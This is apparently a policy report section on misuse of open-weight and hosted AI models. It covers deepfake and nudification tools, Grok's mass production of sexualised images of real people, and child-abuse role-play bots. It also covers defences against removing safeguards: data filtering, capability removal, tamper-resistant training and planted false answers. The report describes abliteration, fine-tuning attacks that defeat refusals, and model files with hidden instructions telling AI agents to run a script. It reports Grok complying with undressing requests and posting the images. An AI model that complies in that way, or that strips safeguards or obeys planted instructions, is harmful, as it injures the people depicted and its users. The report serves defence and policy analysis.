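### Downloadable imitations of real people

An image model's developer usually publishes one general model, and other people then publish small files that adapt it to draw a particular person. An ordinary home computer is powerful enough to make one of these files. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study from May 2025, used the metadata published with each file to identify almost 35,000 of them on two popular repositories, mostly on a model-sharing site other than Hugging Face. About 96% were of women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for making sexual images without consent.

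The study counted model variants, not the images people made with them. Some variants may be used for satire or fan art, while a single popular one could be used to make thousands of abusive images. The count also leaves out private variants, which probably include most of those that imitate someone the maker knows.

Earlier research on repositories and dedicated services found that most targets of sexual images made without consent were female celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous message board, reports that open-source tools and users who make images for one another have extended this abuse to people who aren't famous. Newer image editors can also alter a photograph without a special variant, so counts of variants will capture a shrinking share of the problem.

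### Nudification tools on Hugging Face

When one site bans AI models that depict real people without their consent, users can move the models to another site. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described more than 5,000 such models that had reappeared on Hugging Face after another site banned them under pressure from payment companies.

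The AI news site Transformer gave Hugging Face links to models it had found for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, including teenagers. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others online, and it didn't ban the prolific uploaders the article described.

Another Transformer investigation, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reported that the site had tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures, including the former official, sitting members of Congress and a top judge. The tools were explicitly intended for that purpose, so Hugging Face could not have mistaken them for general image editors if it had checked. The investigation came out in the same month that Hugging Face's chief executive said he was visiting Washington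 to discuss open-source AI with policymakers. It doesn't show how many images people made with the tools.

A separate audit provides some evidence of demand. Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets people run a model in the cloud without downloading it. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the most prominent image-editing Spaces as of June 25, 2026, by asking the models behind them to undress a woman in an AI-made picture. Seven of the nine top models complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026).

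AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of monitored user requests were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which works out to about 61% of all monitored requests. AI Forensics also found that 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor. It found signs of checks on the finished images in only 3% of the Spaces it audited.

These figures describe a group of image editors rather than Hugging Face as a whole, and some of the requests may have failed. Unlike a downloaded file, a Space runs in the cloud, so Hugging Face could require a filter on requests or images, or shut the Space down.

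Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual images made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. A senator cited those rules in a July 30 letter, posted on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), and asked the company what immediate and long-term steps it would take.

### Grok

Grok is a closed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on X, his social network. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. Users could ask it to undress the person in a photo or show them in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly.

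The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced from December 29 to January 8, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in total. An estimated 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

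*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. These appeared over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH's estimate for women was close, at almost 2 million over 11 days.

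The estimate for children is less certain. It corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The AI classifier may also have misjudged people's ages.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images can't be compared directly with the 6,310 images that the IWF judged criminal in the first half of 2026. "Sexualised" is a much broader term than "illegal", and one of the images CCDH counted was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to show her in a bikini. CCDH was also estimating the total number of such images Grok produced, while the IWF counts only what its analysts find.

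X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, called the situation "disgusting and shameful", and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). AI Forensics reports that in June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make such images or lack reasonable safeguards against them, and that the ban was due to apply from December 2.

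It is unclear how far output fell. CCDH's sample ends the day before the first restriction, so it provides a baseline but no later figures to compare it with. The first restriction was evidently incomplete, because The Star reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images and undress people. Charging for the feature would not have made the images less harmful, although a payment record makes a user easier to identify. The January 14 limits applied to the content itself.

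X could impose those limits on all users at once because their requests went through a service it controlled. Nobody can do that to a downloaded image model, and an offender has little need for a newer version because the old copy is already good enough. The old copy also stays useful, unlike an old hacking model, which gradually loses value as defenders repair the flaws it can find.

The change could not remove any copies of the images that people had saved or reposted before January 14. Because Grok's weights were private, X had the means to stop the abuse, but for more than two weeks Grok had fewer effective safeguards against this kind of request than a permissive platform that blocks sexual images of real people.

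### Sexual role-play involving children

Sexual role-play in which a character is a child is distinct from lawful fiction about adults, though the same model can write both. Researchers who catalogued applications built on models without safeguards found that some of the sexual role-play services offered content involving children.

Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts have found companion chatbots modelled as children that encourage users to act out sexual abuse. Some sites offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside them. Members of the public told the IWF they had reached such services through advertisements on mainstream social media.

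Over two months in 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on 17 reports of AI-made child abuse images on one chatbot website. Most were in the least serious of the three legal categories and showed girls aged 11 to 13. The images appeared in the site's character gallery and behind the chat window. The IWF had no legal power to test whether the chatbots had made the images, so it could not establish which model produced them.

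Abusive text is harder to count than images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) works on images and video, so its figures leave out text-only conversations. When an adult role-plays the sexual abuse of an invented child, the harm is less direct. The main concerns are that such role-play makes abuse seem normal and lets offenders rehearse it. A chatbot that steers a conversation with a child towards sex can harm the child even when no image or offender is involved.

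An operator can allow sexual role-play between adults and block role-play that sexualizes children. Even abliteration.ai says that it blocks text describing child sexual abuse. A service that hosts adult fiction can apply a similar rule, though it will make mistakes about characters whose age is unclear. When someone runs a model on a private machine, there is no operator to apply such a rule, so the only limit is what the model still refuses.

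### Which tools produced the known material

The IWF considers open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make child abuse images, because the models run privately and nobody moderates the requests. The charity's analysts have seen offenders warn one another against cloud services, including Grok, for fear that a company's records could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. The IWF's published counts don't show what share of the material came from permissive tools.

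This is good evidence about the people on those forums, who care a great deal about anonymity, but weaker evidence about a teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes linked to more than 200 schools and universities and to the military. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Many young offenders probably use a ready-made app or bot rather than install a model. Such a service may run an open-weight model, but its users and the people who find the pictures usually can't tell.

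An image's metadata may name the model and any variants that produced it, but people can delete this information. Offenders' claims about which tool they used are even less reliable. In January 2026, a member of a dark web forum shared 16 images and said Grok had made them. The IWF judged three of them criminal but could not verify where they came from. Even deciding whether an image is synthetic has become difficult. Analysts used to look for an unnaturally polished finish, but many recent fakes are grainy and badly lit. Sometimes analysts know an image is fake only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened.

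Investigators can learn more when they have access to the offender's computer or a company's records. A seized computer may still hold the model, and a hosted service may be able to link an image to an account if it keeps logs. But these methods work only after police have identified a suspect or a service, so the cases solved this way aren't a representative sample.

Guarded services can also contribute without making illegal images themselves. IWF analysts found offenders who had hidden their purpose from mainstream chatbots and got technical help running open-source image models. In a 2024 British case, by contrast, a man was convicted after using the AI function of a commercial graphics program to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, some of which he sold.

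Open-weight models therefore probably produce most of the material that committed offenders make and trade. Hosted services may matter more for fake nude images of classmates, colleagues and strangers, because these services require no installation and Grok was built into a social network that people already used.

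## What developers can do before they release weights

Once the weights are public, a developer can rely only on safeguards built into them. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them take a lot of training and data. But only one person has to do this, because everyone else can then download the altered copy.

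### Filtering the training data

Developers can first reduce risk before training, by filtering the data the model will learn from. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. A keyword check let through more than 90% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all the others, including many harmless ones. A milder filter used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

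The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

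The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, in 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment to the weights). The models resisted this, and withstood more than ten times as much training as the best defences that developers add later. Further training on harmless text, which companies often do to adapt a model to their own work, did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly broke the defences added later.

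In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much, since the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Good training data is harder to get. The dataset used in the attack and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. That would stop most people working alone, but not a well-funded group, or a novice who finds a copy of the model that such a group has retrained and published.

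Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing text while running the model. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A second defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, largely prevented this, but no model withstood the combination of further training and supplied text.

Someone who has already found the right passage can read it without a model, so the model may add little. But real projects require finding and combining many sources, and human experts search their own field better than novices do. If models also search better in fields they know, a filtered model would still be less useful to an attacker. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

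It is uncertain how well these results apply to the strongest models. O'Brien's models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in larger models. But larger models may also learn more from each document, so a filter may have to catch more of the unwanted ones. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and costly training run.

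Some developers of gene and protein models already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's training data excludes many viral proteins. Before the 2026 study of protein models, nobody had tested how well filtering withstands tampering in such models.

Filtering is harder to justify for knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that filtering is still safer, because the safeguards developers add later are so weak. For closed models, it suggests a filtered version for the public and an unfiltered version for trusted users. A developer could adapt the idea by publishing only the filtered weights and keeping the unfiltered model in a guarded deployment, but might have to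 pay for two training runs. *DETER* (2026) explores using the dangerous text to make the model harder to train on that subject later.

Filtering the text for the first phase of training would probably not have prevented GLM-5.3's hacking ability. According to the business news site KrASIA, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to later training on long software tasks. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than planned. By the time a developer discovers an unplanned gain like this, it is too late to filter the original data.

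### Removing a capability after training

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer may want to remove a dangerous capability and keep the rest. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), who work for the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can do this. They wanted a method that would leave related skills intact and withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration.

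The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about geography and film directors. They also tested whether a model could lose its ability to program in Perl without getting worse at Python or Bash. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters. None of the methods met all the requirements, and the experiments failed in four ways.

One kind of edit hid some knowledge without removing it. The edited models became worse at completing geographical facts, but they still favoured the right answer every time when the researchers offered possible answers and asked yes-or-no questions. A test that used only direct questions would have missed this.

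Edits to the whole network were also hard to stop at the right moment. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In three of five later runs, the model got worse at Bash before the edit had removed enough of its Perl ability. Edits to a single layer were easier to control and did little damage to related skills, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

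Rounding caused the third problem. Developers usually publish models with less precise numbers than they used in training, and this rounding can erase small changes. In early tests, the effect of some edits was two to seven times smaller in the saved copy than it had seemed during training. A developer who tests only the training version may therefore publish a model that still has the capability.

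Finally, Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating the parts of a model that hold a piece of knowledge. None clearly worked better than editing the model without locating those parts first.

These experiments can't show that removal is impossible, and dangerous skills in a much larger model may behave differently from Perl. But the methods failed on easy, harmless targets, so developers have little reason to trust them with dangerous ones. Proud and Fram conclude that removing skills after training isn't enough by itself to show that an open-weight model is safe. They plan to test training methods that confine a subject to one part of the network that developers could remove before release.

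### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and protect the model's refusals. In tamper-resistant training, which became a well-known defence for language models in 2024, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until its safeguards survive them. Later work, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), defeated such defences.

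Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences survive only several hundred steps when other teams test them. Those that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 10,000-step result for data filtering also came from the researchers who built the filter, and Casper helped lead that study, so an independent attack on their models would be valuable.

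These defences may fail partly because each prepares a model for only a narrow class of attacks. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing under one kind of tampering, and most of the refusals survived it. But a different kind of tampering overcame the training in all the models, even at the smallest amount they tried.

### Giving false answers to attackers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained models to behave normally as released but to give confident answers with a critical error once someone has stripped their safeguards. In the earlier formula, (1 − *r*) × *c*, this defence is meant to lower the success rate *c* rather than protect the refusal rate *r*.

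The method met its targets on seven of eight models. After an attack, 51–90% of those models' answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. A compliance test would miss the difference because the defended models still appear to answer nearly every request.

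An AI judge produced these figures. A human expert confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had flagged in a sample, but also found many in answers it had passed. Undefended models make such mistakes too, and Russinovich estimates that correcting for the judge's errors would roughly halve the benefit.

An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 answers, the researchers recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of the tested requests on one model and 63% on another. Someone with an outside source of correct information can undo much of the defence. The defence doesn't affect jailbreaks, and it is useless if a clean copy of the model is already public, so it suits only new models.

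The defence also endangers honest users. Many people choose modified models for privacy, fiction or security work, and may not know that the original developer planted false answers. A security tester or a worried relative could easily ask something that the model treats as dangerous. The errors also spread beyond the subjects used in training. After an attack, 41% of one defended model's answers on other harmful tasks that involve a procedure had a fatal flaw by the simplest count, compared with 8% for the same model attacked without the defence.

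The defense may affect even people who use the model as released. The defended version of gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for harmless laboratory procedures about five percentage points more often than the original. Most of the other models changed less.

A wrong answer can still be dangerous. An altered chemical procedure might fail to make a weapon but still injure the person who tries it, or the neighbours. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models.

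The researcher who studied planted errors as a defense has not released any of the defended models. He says a release would need a warning on the model's page and a way to trace altered copies, but anyone redistributing the model could easily drop the warning. Planted errors might be defensible if a developer could confine them to instructions for mass-casualty weapons and show that the errors make those instructions safer. The study shows neither, so the method isn't ready for models the public will use.

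### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also release a model in stages. While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work in August 2026, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios. Paying customers could use it through Z.ai's service, but the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for partners and verified users.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick. The delay had applied only to the flagship model. On August 27, TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that the company had already published a smaller version.

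The delay probably did little to make the published model safer. Other developers released modified versions within days, and Anthropic found in tests that the official version's safeguards often failed. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would change or use the model after release. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them.

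The partners got time to find and report flaws before attackers had the model. But closed models already gave some defenders a head start of about four months, and two weeks would lengthen it by only about an eighth. The extra time helps most if the partners had no access to an equally capable closed model.

Delaying a release is more useful if the developer is willing to cancel it. Casper and colleagues favour staged release partly because it lets developers discover unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. A developer should therefore decide in advance which findings would extend the delay or keep the weights private. Otherwise, the weights may come out on schedule even if partners report a serious danger.

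Other intermediate stages are less developed. A company could keep part of the model on its own computers, but this slows the model down, and researchers don't know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part. It could also tie the model to special hardware, which many users lack. A third option is to publish encrypted weights and control the key that users need. Current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has more than 700 billion.

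### Testing the worst case

Before publishing, a developer can test a model by trying to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

Researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a model's safeguards withstand tampering. Small differences in the training data or settings can decide whether an attack works, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Most studies try only fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or edit their weights directly. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a developer can safely skip.

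A failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless the same attack works on an undefended model. Developers should test the exact files they plan to publish and ask for the same knowledge in several ways, since Proud and Fram found that which files are tested and how the questions are asked can both change the result.

GLM-5.3 shows how far a model can change after its release. Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, so another company with enough computing power and suitable training tasks could in principle have done the same. GLM-5.3's score for exploiting flaws was more than twice as high as GLM-5.2's, and a true worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to account for that increase.

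### Which users each measure stops

| Measure | Whom it can stop or slow | Who can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | People who lack the missing information, even if they use a modified copy | People who supply the text, retrain the model or find a retrained copy | Little computing power, but some useful knowledge |
| Removal after training | People who ask only direct questions | Anyone who retrains the model or finds a retrained copy | Damage to related skills |
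| Tamper-resistant refusals | People who make a brief or unskilled attempt to remove them | Skilled attackers and anyone who downloads their copies | Often general knowledge and fluency |
| False answers | Users of stripped copies who can't check the answers | People with outside information, jailbreaks or, for some models, many repeated questions | Errors that can mislead or injure honest users |
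| Staged release | Everyone without early access, until the weights are public | Everyone afterwards | A wait for lawful users |
| Worst-case testing | Everyone, if the developer then withholds a dangerous model | Attackers with better methods than the testers | Expert staff, specialist data and computing power |

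## What repositories, hosts and payment companies can do

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but most people still rely on other companies to get or use a modified copy. Each of these companies sees only part of what a user does.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | How users get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Files, descriptions, uploaders and download counts | Downloads from its own site | Find a copy on another site |
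| Registry that installs models, such as Ollama's | Files and download counts | Installation with one command | Download the file elsewhere and load it by hand |
| Inference provider | Requests, answers, accounts and payments | A single request or a whole account | Switch providers, or buy enough hardware |
| Cloud company | Who rents its machines and how heavily they use them | The rental | Rent elsewhere |
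| App store | An app's description and how it behaves during review | Distribution through the store | Use a website instead |
| Payment company | Who pays whom, and how much | Card payments to a business | Pay in cryptocurrency, or use a free model |

Normally only the inference provider can see what someone asks a model. A repository's operator may know that a file has been downloaded 10,000 times, but not whether people are using it to write novels or malware.

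### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", but the promise does not settle what will happen to modified models.

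The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. On December 4, Nvidia still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to spread or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the policy as it stood in May 2026. Neither rule mentions models modified to remove their refusals.

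The policy is stricter about child abuse material and pro-terror content. Users who upload anything that could generate either must first take steps to reduce that risk, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It is hard to see how someone who has removed a model's refusals could meet that requirement. Every abliterated model failed Tech Against Terrorism's autumn test. ConductAtlas also notes that Hugging Face has reserved the right to act on content outside its listed categories, so it could remove far more models than it does without changing its policy.

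Automated checks are of little help here. Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan looks for harmful code hidden in the file but doesn't test whether the model will write harmful code when asked.

### One removal in October

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, Stokel-Walker reported in November. In early October, the company took down a modified GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. But it left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker, who says the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it.

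A third version of GLM-5.3, from a different maker, also stayed online. Its page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its maker claims it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

No obvious rule explains these decisions. If Hugging Face objects to marketing a model for attacks, it should also have removed the version with the ransomware claim. If it objects to what the model can do, it had little reason to keep the same maker's other version of GLM-5.3. The company may just act on complaints as they arrive. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises collaborative solutions to conflicts between users. That can work when one user insults another, but the future victims of a hacking tool don't know they have anything to complain about.

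### Where to draw the line

GitHub faced a similar problem with hacking tools long before people uploaded modified language models. It allows code that serves both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people publish it with good intentions. It may restrict access to such code to disrupt an attack that is under way, but only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, according to GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits*. It is stricter about AI tools for making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It considers the context of these tools, including how a project is configured and marketed, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*.

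A moderator can enforce a rule based on marketing just by reading the model's page, but a maker can easily evade it by uploading the same weights under a blander name. Even then, people who search for a hacking model are less likely to find one that isn't labeled as one.

Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automates abliteration, thinks removing a model's refusals is no reason to take it down. He told Stokel-Walker that the removal turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't decide what people will ask. In an NPR report republished by WYSU, he argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". He also says most demand for modified models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The evidence on users doesn't support this claim, since sexual role-play and stories appear far more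 often than research on the pages of models without safeguards. Much of that use is lawful too.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. He also grants that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

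After the July break-in at Hugging Face, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urged security teams to prepare an open model on their own machines, but the open model that had helped Hugging Face was unmodified.

Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly favours a middle way between full developer control and almost no restrictions, and would like research on customising models without removing every safeguard. A crime novelist, for example, could use a model that writes convincing threats but still refuses to design a chemical weapon. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would keep its remaining refusals once people could download and edit it.

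A repository could also restrict only modified versions of the few models that are best at hacking or biology, and leave small modified models alone. This would apply to a renamed GLM-5.3, if moderators could tell what it was derived from, and would not affect thousands of weak models that people use for fiction.

The work seems manageable. At ten minutes a page, checking 6,500 models would take about 1,080 hours, or a little over six months for one full-time moderator. Testing a model would take much more work than checking its page, but few models would need testing.

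### Erasing a model or making it harder to find

A case in November 2026 showed how much a takedown can achieve when nobody would defend the files. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious files. Two contained a program for taking over Windows computers, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The five had 2,428 downloads between them. The title refers to victims, but a download doesn't show that the attack worked.

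At least four of the five had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the attackers were apparently targeting people who wanted modified models. Those people routinely download files from strangers, a risk that customers of a guarded service don't take.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, two days after Düzgün published the results. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama's registry, where the page showed 173 downloads. Anyone who had already downloaded a file from either site still had it.

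Cornelißen recognised the file by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so repositories and registries could share a list of banned hashes and block exact copies automatically. But redistributors compress or convert models, which changes their hashes.

Erasing a model requires finding every copy. Suppose Hugging Face hosts a popular modified model and nine repackaged copies of it, and moderators have a 90% chance of finding each of the ten. If those chances are independent, they will find all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Even then, they can't remove copies on other sites or private disks.

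Making a model harder to find is a more realistic aim. In the same example, moderators would remove nine of the ten files on average, and a casual visitor might find none. This would hardly hinder an organised group. People with little skill or patience, such as a teenager curious about explosives, are the most likely to give up.

Small differences in convenience seem to affect which models developers use. Many use the same family of modified models mainly because Ollama's registry carries it by default. If the registry made an unmodified model the default, developers who never cared about refusals would probably use that instead.

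Repositories could also concentrate on the largest redistributors. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain, because three accounts made about half of the copies. Removing particular files would be fairer than closing whole accounts, since one of the three belongs to a student who converts models in bulk, and modified models are only a small part of that output. Other people could also start making copies in their place, since demand would remain.

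Hugging Face lets people tag a repository as not suitable for all audiences, which shows visitors a warning. Visitors can dismiss the warning with one click or turn off such warnings altogether. The warning may spare someone an unpleasant surprise, but it will do little to stop a person who came for the model. Requiring an account and a stated purpose would deter more people and leave a record, but it would also somewhat reduce the privacy of lawful users.

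### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

A developer's licence can forbid users to remove safeguards, as Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 and later versions do. But many Qwen and DeepSeek models come under the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has such a ban, and anyone may alter and republish those models. Anyone who wants to avoid Meta's terms can therefore start from a different model.

Developers show little sign of enforcing these bans against hobbyists. About 30% of the modified models counted on Hugging Face up to March 2026, or roughly 3,500 repositories, are based on Llama. Some derive from versions released before the ban, and Meta may have had others removed, but the number that remain suggests enforcement is not systematic.

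Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published rules on how people may use their models. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. These figures come from a 2023 survey and measure how open developers were about enforcement, not how often they enforced their rules.

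Repositories can also enforce other people's licences. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that the terms of a separate piece of software ruled out "political purposes". But according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the site kept similar models of Joe Biden, who was then the US president. If a repository applies licences only when it suits the company, it is using them as an excuse for removals.

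Licences are more useful against businesses than against anonymous hobbyists, who have much less to lose. A model's developer can find a company that sells access to the model, threaten to sue, and ask the company's suppliers to stop serving the company.

### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies influenced Civitai, a site for sharing image models, more than years of bad publicity did. Reporters had shown that people used the site's models to make pornography of real people without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models that depict real people.

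Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when the site first indicated that its rules would change, and they worked faster after the announcement. 404 Media found that they had downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The notice was fair to people who had made lawful fan art, but it also gave everyone time to copy the other models.

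The ban may still have reduced the supply. Oxford researchers had counted almost 35,000 models of real people in May 2025, mostly on Civitai, and the 5,000 that reappeared were about a seventh of that. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods, and nobody knows how many models people kept privately or moved elsewhere. People probably saved the most popular models, so the harm may have fallen by much less than the number of models.

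Payment pressure works best on businesses that depend on card payments from individuals, such as subscription services for sexual role-play. It has no effect on someone who shares a model for free. It can also restrict lawful material, because a payment company that wants to protect its reputation has little reason to distinguish abusive pictures from lawful adult fiction. Demands limited to clear harms, such as nonconsensual sexual images of real people, would spare lawful customers and be easier to defend.

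### App stores and cloud companies

Apple and Google can reject a nudification app, or remove it when they discover what it does. This matters most for users who would never install a model themselves. But an app can pass review and connect to a different model later. Some apps run whatever model file the user loads, so a reviewer can't judge them by the worst file someone might open. App stores have no control over chatbots that people use in a web browser.

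Cloud companies matter more for large models, because most people who want to run a model the size of GLM-5.3 privately have to rent a machine. The cloud company knows who pays for the machine, but it doesn't normally look at what customers run, and hospitals and banks depend on that privacy. It can still act when someone reports an attack from one of its machines. Many inference providers also rent their hardware, so a cloud company could refuse to serve a permissive host that ignores complaints.

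### What inference providers could take on

Inference providers have the most control over models too large to run at home. They can also cut off users of smaller models, such as the Russian state hackers whose malware relied on Hugging Face's hosted service.

A provider could check identities only where the danger justifies it. Anyone could use a small model anonymously, while customers who want to use a modified version of a leading model for hacking would have to show that they work in security and have permission to test their targets. These requirements would exclude some honest independent researchers, so the provider would need another way for them to qualify, such as a reference from a company whose security flaws they have reported.

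A provider can run a classifier while the model answers and store only the exchanges it flags for, say, 30 days. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for that long. Storing only flagged exchanges protects most customers' privacy, but it misses attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. Detecting those attacks requires at least a short record of everything an account has asked, which security testers have good reason to object to.

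Providers could also report serious abuse to the police and warn one another about the accounts responsible. Publishing the number of accounts, bans and reports would help researchers, because records of AI-assisted crime rarely show how many people used a service without harming anyone. However, a person needs to review each report to the police, because a classifier could mistake malware analysis for an attack and lead the police to investigate defenders.

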